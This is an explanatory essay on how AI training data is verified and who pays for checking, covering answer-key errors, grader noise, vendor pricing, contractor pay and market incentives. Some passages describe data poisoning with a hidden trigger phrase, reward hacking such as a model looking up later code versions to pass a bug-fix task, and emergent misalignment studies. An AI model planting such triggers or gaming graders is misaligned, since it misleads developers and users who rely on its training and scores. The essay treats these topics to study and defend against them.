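# Who Pays to Verify AI Training Data, and Whether It Changes How Models Behave

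## What is checked when training data is verified?

Training data is the material from which a machine-learning model learns its abilities and habits. For a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots and coding agents, most of this material is text, including web pages, books, program code, exam questions, conversations, and judgements of these by people or other models. Developers collect some of it and produce the rest. It is harder to tell how much of it they check, partly because there is so much. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text alone. Someone reading five tokens a second without a break would need over 60,000 years to read it all.

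Verifying a data item means establishing that it is correct, that its stated origin is true, that the developer may lawfully use it, and that it suits its purpose. How much a fault matters depends on how the developer uses the item, and developers use data in five ways. An invented item that could be used in all five ways is the equation x² = 9 with an answer key that lists only 3. The answer given is correct, but the key is incomplete because (−3)² is also 9.

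### One equation, five uses

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the data. The model passes over documents and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the quantity that training maximises as

Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₀, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

where xₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An item here is a document. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI for which they published the data of every stage; the pretraining mix holds about six trillion tokens, crawled web pages and academic PDFs among them. Faults at this stage include false statements, text that a PDF converter has garbled and pages that somebody had no right to copy. A web page with the words "Solve x² = 9. Answer: x = 3" makes the model slightly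 more likely to stop after the 3. Plenty of other pages give both roots, so one such page hardly matters. A worksheet with copies on thousands of sites might.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that after pretraining, a model continues text but does not follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to follow them. Each item is now a prompt with a reply for the model to imitate, and a fault is anything in the reply that the developer would not want the model to copy. For x² = 9, the reply might say "Take the square root of both sides, so x = 3," which misses x = −3. The damage could spread further than it did from the web page, because the model copies the step as well as the result, and the same step loses a root whenever a square equals a positive number.

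In preference learning an item is a preference pair: two replies to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any reply a score r, and then train the language model to produce replies that score well. (Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves.) A standard assumption is that reply A beats reply B with probability

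1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so that equal scores mean even odds and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The fault to look for is a label on the wrong reply. Suppose A is "x = 3", B is "x = 3 or x = −3", and an annotator with the incomplete key in hand marks A as better. Training then pushes r_A above r_B. Nothing in the label records why A won, and the reward model may come to favour short replies, or replies with a single answer, on prompts that have nothing to do with algebra.

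Reinforcement learning gives the model no reply to imitate. An item, or RL task, is a problem together with a grader: the test, answer key or judging model that decides whether an attempt earns reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, set out how a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, turns rewards into learning. The model makes several attempts at one problem, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

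A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model tries to solve x² = 9 eight times, giving both roots in six attempts and only 3 in the other two. A strict grader using the incomplete key gives the two incomplete answers a reward of 1 and the six complete answers 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each incomplete answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each complete one −0.58. With the right key, the complete answers would get +0.58 and the incomplete ones −1.73. The model could already solve the problem most of the time, but training with the incomplete key makes it less likely to give both roots. Once all eight attempts leave out −3, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so nothing in this task will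 move the model back toward the complete answer.

The remaining use is evaluation. A test question looks much like an RL task, but nobody trains on the result. With the short key, which omits −3, a model that gives both roots loses a mark and a model that forgets −3 gains one. This error doesn't change the model itself, but it misleads people who may act on the score. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, built a suite of tests to guide their decisions while developing the base model. If the developer uses the same key for training and testing, training makes the model worse while raising its score. A test question can also be faulty even when its answer key is correct. If the question appeared in the training data, a right answer may show only that the model has memorised it.

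Incomplete answer keys are fairly common. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a set of maths problems that earlier researchers had paired with supposedly wrong answers. They asked GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, to find every valid answer to each problem, and found that the original key was missing some for 9.0% of the problems. They separately counted errors in the program that compares answers with the key. Together, the two faults meant that 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were right.

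Comparison errors can be very common. For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 replies to maths problems that a standard checking program had rejected, and had two language models recheck them. Both models marked the reply correct in 38.5% of cases, and when the researchers checked 200 of these by hand, they disagreed with only one of those verdicts. In one example, the answer key reads 1 ± √19 and the rejected reply writes out the two roots separately. Completing the key for x² = 9 may therefore not be enough, because a crude grader can still reject "3 and −3" if the new key reads "±3".

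### Four questions about an item

Besides whether the equation is correct, a developer might want to know its provenance: the record of where it came from, who made it and on what terms others may use it. A teacher may have written the answer key, a program may have scraped it from the back of a textbook, or a language model may have generated it. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit, guided by legal and AI experts, that traced the sources and licences of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 collections. Provenance does not settle whether use is lawful, since a developer can know exactly where a dataset came from and find no licence attached. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) describes unspecified licences on public datasets as a grey zone. It adds that text generated by a language model may contain proprietary material from that model's own training data.

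Whether data is fit for purpose depends on how it will be used. An answer key for x² = 9 that lists 3 but not −3 is complete if x is the side length of a square with area 9. Even with a perfect key, x² = 9 would be a poor RL task for a strong model, because every attempt would succeed and every advantage would be zero.

An item can pass one of these checks and fail another, and public documents tend to cover some checks better than others. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, covers nearly all of them for systems the Act classes as high-risk. It lists data origin, labelling, cleaning and suitability, and requires datasets to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of their purpose. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 has entries for data sources, website owners' opt-outs and removal of illegal content, but none for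 how much of the data is correct.

Verification is easily confused with generation and cleaning. Generation is the creation of an item, as when someone writes a problem or a model produces a reply to it. Cleaning means removing, correcting or down-weighting items that verification has found faulty, such as adding −3 to the answer key after a check shows that it also solves the equation. Developers do not always use the terms this way. Anthropic reports that for Claude Sonnet 5.5 it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Deduplication removes extra copies of a page, but the remaining copy may still contain the wrong answer.

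Even a real verification procedure may establish less than its name suggests. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a paper on a science and maths model, describes an automatic check that its developers built after noticing that some of their answer keys were wrong. One language model solves each question and a second judges whether the solution matches the key. If it does not, the first model gets four more tries, then sixteen, and a single match is enough to keep the question. This should catch keys that no solution ever matches. It would probably pass x² = 9 with the key 3, because only one solution has to overlook −3. Zhu and Kang's request for *every* valid answer would find the missing root. It also takes more work, and the price of checking is a large part of why developers accept weaker checks.

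### Random, systematic and planted faults

A label is the judgement attached to an item, such as a right answer or a choice between two replies, and label noise is the share of labels that are wrong. That percentage doesn't show whether the errors depend on the item. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) contrasts labels that flip with a fixed probability with labels whose chance of being wrong depends on the item, and finds that the second kind is common in practice. Measurement science has long distinguished the two. JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, the field's international vocabulary, has separate entries for random and systematic measurement error.

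Random errors are slips, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong box. Sampling measures them well, and repetition reduces them. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 decisions of a judging model, found no mistakes, and concluded with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 3%. If the rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would contain no mistakes less than one time in twenty. If three annotators each err 10% of the time, independently, their majority errs 2.8% of the time.

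Systematic errors follow a pattern, and both remedies can fail to catch them. Suppose the person writing an answer key always drops the negative root, and one problem in a hundred is a quadratic. The overall error rate is only 1%, but every quadratic is wrong. Adding two annotators with the same habit would not correct the key. The same problem can arise when language models are the judges, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report a finding that nine leading judge models together provide about as much information as two independent votes. Finding a systematic error requires checking error rates for each type of item, or using a method that does not depend on the annotators' habits, such as substituting −3 back into the equation.

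In reinforcement learning, the pattern of grader errors also matters because a model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, whereas random errors stay at a constant rate during training, as Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. In their arithmetic experiments, random errors mostly slowed learning. Some systematic errors in favour of wrong answers ruined it, even when the grader made very few of them at the start.

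Planting errors in training data to change how a model behaves is called data poisoning. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) treated hostile annotators as a separate problem from careless ones and found comparatively little research on attacks through labels. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has since published a taxonomy that classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge and by the stage at which the attack happens. Sampling is a poor defence against a small number of planted items. If an attacker plants 100 items among a million, a random sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing any of them. Reading the items may not help either, since an attacker can write them to look right. For example, a set of algebra solutions could be flawless except that they omit −3 when the problem contains a certain odd phrase. It is more useful to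 check the data's provenance (who could add to the dataset and whether anyone has altered it since) and to test the finished model for hidden triggers.

### Behaviour and capability

Bad data can damage a model's alignment or its capability. Alignment-relevant behaviour covers honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task), harmful advice, sabotage and hidden triggers. Capability is what a model can do, usually measured by accuracy on tasks.

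A model that answers x² = 9 with "3" may never have learned that negative numbers have squares, which would be a gap in capability. Or it may give −3 when a user asks for all the roots but omit it wherever a grader has rewarded the short answer, which is closer to reward hacking. Both models get the same mark on the test question, so the mark doesn't show which problem a model has. When Zhu and Kang trained a model entirely on wrong answers, it scored 9 points lower on a standard maths benchmark than the same model trained on clean data. That is a real loss, but it doesn't show whether the model became less honest.

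In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to distinguish misalignment from loss of capability. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets of the kind that can cause emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples. They then scored eight types of misbehaviour and separately tested knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. One of the eight types is hallucination, which they score against known facts, so a model that has merely forgotten things looks more misaligned. They therefore flag any case in which misbehaviour rises while capability falls by more than 5 percentage points.

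On their scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift, 0.57, but also lost 6.7 points of capability, so part of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much capability, 5.9 points, but shifted by only 0.22. Qwen3-8B shifted by 0.24, while its capability rose by a point. The researchers trained each combination only once and used language models as judges, so small differences deserve little weight. Still, the Qwen result is hard to attribute to a general loss of ability.

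Models with similar ability can also behave differently. In the simulated crimes of *VirtualCrime* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out their moves almost equally well but differed widely in their tendency to do excessive harm.

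## What do making and checking data cost, and who bears the bill?

The cost of a check depends on what it has to establish. Confirming that 3 solves x² = 9 takes a few seconds, but someone has to solve the equation again to discover that the answer key omits −3, which takes about as long as writing the key did. The cost of making an item varies even more. Developers copy most web pages for free and pay thousands of dollars for some RL tasks, so the balance between the two costs varies widely across uses of data.

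### Pretraining text

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what developers would have spent if they had paid people to write their pretraining text. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they multiplied the number of words in the training set by a price per word. They assumed that a writer types 30 words a minute without pausing and earns $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or $150 for a 70,000-word novel. They compared the total with the cost of training the model, including hardware, energy and, for some models, staff salaries. For every model, the text would have cost more than the training, usually 10 to 1,000 times as much. It would have cost about 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3.

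Kandpal and Raffel's price per word is surely too low, as they intended. At that price, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but the fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. Their total is less clearly an underestimate, because it counts every word regardless of quality, and nobody rebuilding a training set from scratch would pay people to write the spam in it. The ratio also rises when training gets cheaper, which probably partly explains why DeepSeek-V3 stands out.

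The *Britannica* comparison suggests that carefully made text costs roughly 80 cents a word, nearly 400 times the price of typing. The difference pays for research, expert writing, editing and fact-checking. None of these figures isolates the cost of checking.

At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, paying people to write a pretraining set of ten trillion tokens, the minimum that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5, would cost about $16 billion. Paying them the same wage to read it all once, at five tokens a second, would cost about $2.1 billion, or about an eighth as much. Checking it would cost more than reading it, because a reader who stopped to look things up would be far slower.

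Developers use software for this instead because it is much cheaper. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running one takes about two. A filter with 100 million parameters would therefore need roughly 1/3,000 of the computation that it takes to train a 100-billion-parameter model on the same text, or 1/300 if the filter had to read ten pages for each one it kept. Engineers' time, text extraction and deduplication add to the cost. The filter needs so little computation because it makes only simple checks. A small classifier can pick out pages that resemble textbooks, but it will rarely catch a textbook whose answer key omits −3.

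AI developers pay for some of their training text. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) compiles 24 major data deals from 2020 to 2025. OpenAI agreed to pay the newspaper owner News Corp more than $250 million over five years, and Google pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. Microsoft paid $5,000 per title for some HarperCollins books, with half going to the author. Newspaper editors check articles before publication, and a developer benefits from that work whether it licenses the archive or scrapes the same articles without paying.

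### Expert replies and preference labels

In fine-tuning and preference learning, the main cost is people's time. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the hourly rates that hiring platforms advertise on their public job boards. In the four weeks to December 4, 2026, the median for roles open to US residents was $90 an hour in maths and science. It was also $90 in red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Platforms differ enormously within a single field:

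| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

These medians cover roles in all countries, and platforms that hire in poorer countries advertise lower rates. Geography explains only part of the difference between platforms, because among roles open to US residents, the platform medians for law, medicine and finance combined range from $24 to $300.

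A high advertised rate also doesn't guarantee high earnings, because a platform can offer $180 an hour and have very little work to give out. ForkLog, citing the data vendor Labelbox, reports that about 20% of Labelbox's contractors make more than $90 an hour and nearly 10% make more than $120. If other platforms are similar, the $90 median for maths and science is closer to the top of the range of contractor pay than to the middle.

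Suppose an expert at $90 an hour spends half an hour writing a reply for fine-tuning, and a second expert at the same rate spends ten minutes reading it. The reply costs $45 and the check costs $15, a third as much. But a reader who has just followed somebody else's argument may well accept its mistakes. If the second expert works out the answer before seeing the reply, the check costs about $45, as much as the reply.

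Preference labels are harder to check cheaply, because the obvious way to check one person's judgement is to ask someone else. Suppose each comparison takes ten minutes and costs $15. As in the earlier example, a majority vote of three independent annotators cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. For 1,000 preference pairs, the two additional labels per pair cost $30,000 and remove 72 errors, or about $417 per error.

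A developer can get the same result for less by asking the third annotator only when the first two disagree, which would happen for 18% of the pairs. This takes 1,180 additional labels instead of 2,000 and lowers the cost to about $246 per error. The checking still costs more than the original labels did, and it catches fewer errors if the annotators share a bias.

### RL tasks and test questions

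RL tasks cost more than labels because somebody has to write the problem, build the software environment the model will work in, and program a grader. Barber and Denain, in an article for the research group Epoch AI, drew on interviews with 18 people from AI labs and startups that build such tasks. Several interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Very complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare.

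Many tasks also need a replica of a website or program for the model to practise on. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts the price of a website replica at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. A single replica may serve hundreds of tasks. If it serves 200, a $20,000 replica adds $100 to the cost of each task, and a $300,000 replica adds $1,500. A bug in the replica can damage all 200 tasks, so checking the replica is a good use of money. One lab researcher complained that many vendors had AI write their replicas carelessly, and that the results were too buggy to be useful.

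Buyers first want to know that somebody can solve the task. The direct way to find out is a blind solve, in which a second expert attempts the task without seeing the solution. If this takes three hours at $90 an hour, it costs $270, which is more than the cheapest tasks sell for.

The alternative is to have the model attempt the task. Several interviewees wanted to see a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Requiring one success will sometimes reject a good task. If the model's true pass rate is 2%, it has about a 27% chance of failing all 64 attempts, and about an 8% chance of failing all 128. Doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the cost of the test.

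Successful attempts need checking too, because the model may have cheated. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as their top priority. In one of their examples, a model asked to fix a bug in a program finds the fix by looking up later versions of the code. Someone has to read the successful attempts, close the loophole and run the task again, a process that one founder said takes "many many iterations". Barber and Denain give no separate price for any of these checks. For comparison, they cite an estimate by the startup Mechanize that a lab spends about $2,400 on computation for each task in training.

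Checking takes up a smaller share of a task's price when the task is sold exclusively. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a lab pays about four to five times as much for a task if it wants to be the only buyer. If a task cost $1,000 without exclusivity and $4,500 with it, the $270 blind solve would be 27% of the ordinary price but 6% of the exclusive price. The vendor would need about five ordinary buyers to bring the check down to a similar share of its income from the task.

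Developers order test questions from the same companies, but in much smaller numbers. An employee of one startup estimated that requests for training tasks outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. A test question and an RL task need the same parts, so they probably cost about the same to make. Because a benchmark is usually much smaller than a training set, it is affordable to have several people review each question.

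### Developers and data vendors

There are "no good statistics" on what labs spend on data, according to *Feeding the machine*, an article on the data industry. Its rough estimate, from investors and people in the industry, is more than $10 billion in 2025, with about five companies paying most of it. *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, puts spending across all vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding the work that labs do themselves.

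Figures for individual labs conflict. According to ForkLog, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025 and expects to spend $8 billion in 2030. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast that OpenAI will spend $500 million in a year on acquiring training data, and less in later years. Both forecasts could be right if the first covers hiring experts and the second covers buying existing data.

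Both sums are small compared with OpenAI's total research spending. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to audited accounts described in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). The $1 billion it planned to spend on experts and environments would be about 5% of that. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027.

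Anthropic seems to be in a similar position. The news site The Information first reported in September 2025 that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion over an unspecified number of years.

The best-documented vendor is Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals to produce and grade data. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports, citing financial documents, that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that make AI models. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to its chief executive.

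Recent figures for Mercor's rivals are less reliable. PYMNTS's *Surge AI Reportedly Targeting $1 Billion in First-Ever Fundraise* cites a Reuters report that 2024 revenue was more than $1 billion at Surge AI and $870 million at Scale AI. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion, but that figure comes from a profile of the company's founder, not from company accounts.

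Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as these payments, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

A separate report supports the two-thirds figure. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, says Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Mercor's annualized revenue in June was $2 billion, and two thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day. The payments average about $133 per contractor per day, or an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour, so most of the contractors are probably working part-time.

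The margin includes quality control. Barber and Denain say labs pay for vendors' checking procedures and supervision, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say the platform's fee covers coordination, quality assurance and liability. Mercor may spend more on checking than its 33% margin, however, because if some contractors review the work of others, their pay is part of the other two thirds. Some checking may also fall under computing. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, the chief executive's announcement of the new funding, Foody (2026) reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, but he doesn't break down what the models do.

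Checking may limit these companies more than hiring does. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is not especially hard, but "managing them and doing quality control is hard". Another said the only thing keeping revenue from growing faster was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality. A lab researcher worried about contractors who secretly have a language model do the work. Checking that an answer is correct would not reveal who or what produced it.

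### What workers absorb

Workers absorb some of the cost, so it never appears on an invoice. The main US evidence is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, a union that wants to organise these workers, and the campaign group TechEquity. It combines a survey of 160 data workers with 15 longer interviews. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week.

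Two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight without pay earns $11.76 for each hour at the computer. The report also lists unpaid training time among the workers' complaints.

Many employers assign an estimated time to each task, and more than half of the workers who had such estimates felt that they were often too short to do the task accurately. Suppose the estimate is ten minutes, a careful answer takes fifteen, and the employer pays only for the estimate. A worker who takes the full fifteen minutes bears the cost of checking, because their pay falls from $15 an hour to $10. If they submit the answer after ten minutes instead, the developer gets an item that nobody has checked properly. Workers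 may also lack the training to do a task well, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they had not had enough training.

A union has an interest in showing bad conditions, and 160 people are a small sample of a large and varied workforce. The respondents also seem to do different work from the experts on the job boards. One interviewee rates search results for Google rather than advising on medicine at $180 an hour. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how common these conditions are, particularly among highly paid specialists, but better evidence that they exist. Developers could test the complaint about time limits by giving some workers longer and comparing the error rates.

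### Checkers outside the payroll

A lot of checking happens before the data reaches a developer. Wikipedia's volunteer editors compare claims with sources and undo vandalism. On Reddit, volunteer moderators remove spam and abuse from the discussions that the company licenses to Google. Researchers usually review scientific journal articles for free, and the academic publisher Wiley reported $23 million from licensing scientific content to AI companies.

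The people who write the text rarely get a share of the licence fee either. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count only 7 of the 24 deals they list as paying the original creators. They say the other 17 pay only intermediaries such as publishers and platforms. That claim is probably too strong, since their table marks several of the 17 as "unclear", "partial" or not applicable. Journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* are a clear exception, having used their union's bargaining power to secure 25% of the revenue.

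It is debatable whether volunteers are worse off when developers use their work. Wikipedia's editors would check articles whether or not anyone trained a model on them, and copying an article takes nothing away from its readers. Developers gain something valuable without paying, but this doesn't by itself leave the volunteers worse off.

The case is different when AI adds to the volunteers' workload. On arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, volunteer moderators screen the submissions. In October 2026 the site limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap response to AI. The cap protects the moderators' time but makes authors with more papers wait, including those who use no AI. If the screening still gets worse, developers who train on arXiv papers will also get worse data.

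Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations check data that is already in use. Examples include the Data Provenance Initiative's audit and Zhu and Kang's search for missing answers. Universities, foundations and public research budgets generally pay for this work, and developers can read the published results for free. But outside researchers can audit only the data they can access, which excludes RL tasks that a lab has bought for its exclusive use.

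Finally, users contribute their time. Someone who reports that a coding agent invented a function has already lost time to the error and spends more describing it. In return, users may get a free or subsidised service. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe this as an implicit exchange, in which the company's terms of service let it train on people's conversations. Under those terms, a user who types "you forgot −3" may be correcting the next model's training data. Nobody pays the user for this, and the developer still has to check whether the correction is right.

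### Why the ratio is so hard to calculate

The prices above don't show how much is spent on checking data for every dollar spent on making it, because almost all of them are for finished items. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record the type of data, payment, exclusivity and pricing method for each deal, but no separate amount for quality control. One of their categories covers deals in which the buyer pays for work on existing data, but it combines validation with annotation and cleaning.

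Vendors have practical reasons to sell making and checking together. A buyer has to look at a dataset to judge it, and by then may already have a copy, so it is simpler for the vendor to promise a certain quality and include the cost of checking in the price. The two activities also overlap. An expert who writes a maths problem solves it as part of writing it, and this serves as a first check. When a lab runs 64 attempts at a new task to see whether it is solvable, it can use the same attempts to train the model.

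The overlap greatly affects the result, as an invented example shows. A vendor sells an RL task for $1,000. It pays the contractor who wrote the task $500, of which $300 is for the first version and $200 is for closing loopholes that tests exposed. It pays another contractor $170 to review the task and spends $100 on staff time for quality control. The remaining $230 covers overheads and profit.

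If only staff time counts as checking and all payments to contractors count as making, the ratio of checking to making costs is 100 to 670, or 15%. Counting the reviewer's pay as checking raises the ratio to 270 to 500, or 54%. If the $200 for closing loopholes also counts as checking, the ratio is 470 to 300, and checking costs over one and a half times as much as making. Closing a loophole is, strictly speaking, cleaning rather than verification, but a vendor's accounts are unlikely to distinguish the two, and the contractor may not record the hours separately.

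The cost of checking is even harder to see when labs do the work in-house, because it becomes part of researchers' salaries and the computing bill. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently been doing substantially more of the work themselves, to avoid vendors' margins, keep their plans secret and use their own expertise.

A claim such as "labs spend ten times as much on making data as on checking it" is not credible without a definition of checking and support from internal records. The same is true of a vendor's claim that most of its price pays for quality. A small visible budget for checking could mean that little checking takes place, or that the money is recorded elsewhere in the accounts. In either case, the accounts would leave out the unpaid hours of workers, volunteers and users.

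Vendors could supply better evidence without revealing their customers' data. For a random sample of tasks, they could record the hours spent on writing, reviewing and repair, and the number of faults each review found. The hours would give the ratio of checking to making. Combined with the fault counts, they would also give the average cost of finding a fault, which is more useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for another review.

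## Does the market buy too little checking?

Knowing what it costs to find a fault does not tell a developer whether to look for one. That also depends on how much damage the fault would do, and to whom. Let e be the share of items that are faulty, d the chance that a check detects a fault, and L the buyer's loss from each fault that goes unnoticed. A check that costs c per item pays for itself when

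e × d × L > c.

An unnoticed fault may also hurt people outside the transaction, such as users who follow a model's bad advice. If H is this external cost, society as a whole gains from the check when

e × d × (L + H) > c.

The market buys too little checking when c is between e × d × L and e × d × (L + H). In that range, the check is worth its price to everyone together, but not to the buyer who would pay for it.

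### What a missed fault costs the buyer

For RL tasks, part of L is the computation that a lab wastes by training on a faulty task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, explained how they arrived at the estimate of $2,400 per task mentioned earlier. They wrote for Mechanize, which sells RL tasks. An attempt at a problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, took about 20,000 tokens. In their experience attempts at the newest training tasks took about 100,000, and Epoch AI had observed lengths growing fivefold a year, so they expected half a million tokens within a year. They valued these at $15 per million, the public price of output from the model Grok 4, because a lab could otherwise have sold the computation to customers. With 64 attempts at each task, one training run costs

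500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task.

They assumed that a lab uses each task in five runs, which brings the total to $2,400.

Suppose 10% of tasks are faulty, a check catches 80% of the faults, and the lab loses $2,400 on each one it misses. The check is then worth 0.10 × 0.8 × $2,400 = $192 per task. The $270 blind solve described earlier would pay for itself only if the fault rate exceeded 14%. A more thorough check at $500 would be worthwhile for society if L + H exceeded $6,250, which means an H above $3,850. The lab will buy that check only if it bears enough of H itself, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

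The right value of L depends on the kind of fault. If a task is impossible, all 64 attempts fail in the first run, and the lab can drop the task after losing $480. A task with a loophole is worse, because the model scores well on it and the lab has no obvious reason to stop using it. Training on the loophole may also damage the model. The $5,000 in the table is an invented figure for that damage.

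| Effect of the missed fault | L | Value of the check to the lab | H at which a $500 check becomes worthwhile for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wastes one training run | $480 | $38 | $5,770 |
| Wastes five runs | $2,400 | $192 | $3,850 |
| Wastes five runs and damages the model | $7,400 | $592 | Any (the lab gains even if H is zero) |

The rule leaves out false alarms. If the check also rejects 5% of the good tasks, and each of those costs $1,000 to replace, the lab loses an average of $45 per task checked, and the value of the check falls from $192 to $147.

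Some faults are also very hard to detect. Reading a dataset does not show whether its licences and consents are valid, and even an investigation may not settle the question, a problem Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call "legal opacity". If a legal review has a 10% chance of finding a problem instead of 80%, the loss from each problem must be eight times as large to justify the same fee.

### Buying data before seeing it

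A buyer can copy a dataset while judging it, a problem Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the verification paradox. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces it to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who pointed out that people want to inspect information before they buy it but have no reason to pay once they know it. A vendor that lets a lab read 1,000 maths problems has given them away. If the vendor refuses, the lab has to pay for problems that may be wrong.

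Sampling avoids much of this difficulty. If 10% of a vendor's 1,000 problems are faulty, a random sample of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of containing no faulty ones, and the vendor gives away only a twentieth of its stock. But the lab has to choose the sample, because the vendor could pick 50 good problems.

A more ambitious solution is an inspector that forgets whatever it doesn't buy. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated marketplace where language models inspect information this way for buyers. Buyers got better results with inspection. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) lets the inspecting model consult the market for further information, which a second model inspects. A lab's inspector could buy a review of a dataset before deciding whether to buy the dataset. In both schemes, the vendor must trust that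 the buyer's model really forgets, and the inspector may overlook the same missing −3 as everyone else.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that sellers of other digital goods rely on copyright and on technical barriers to copying, though neither works perfectly. Copyright probably protects maths problems less well than novels, since a lab can keep the idea of a problem and change the wording and numbers. But most of the money in this market comes from a few large labs, and vendors might soon stop sending samples to a lab that stole them.

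If buyers cannot judge quality, careful vendors may also struggle to stay in business. The economist George Akerlof described this problem, now known as adverse selection, in a 1970 paper on used cars. In a hypothetical market for RL tasks, a careful vendor spends $1,000 on a task that is worth $1,500 to a lab, and a careless vendor spends $400 on one worth $600. A lab that cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value. When half the tasks are careful work, that average is $1,050, which covers a careful vendor's costs. When only 40% are, it falls to $960, which does not. The careful vendors then leave, and the lab can buy only careless tasks, even though it would have paid enough to cover the cost of careful ones if it could identify them.

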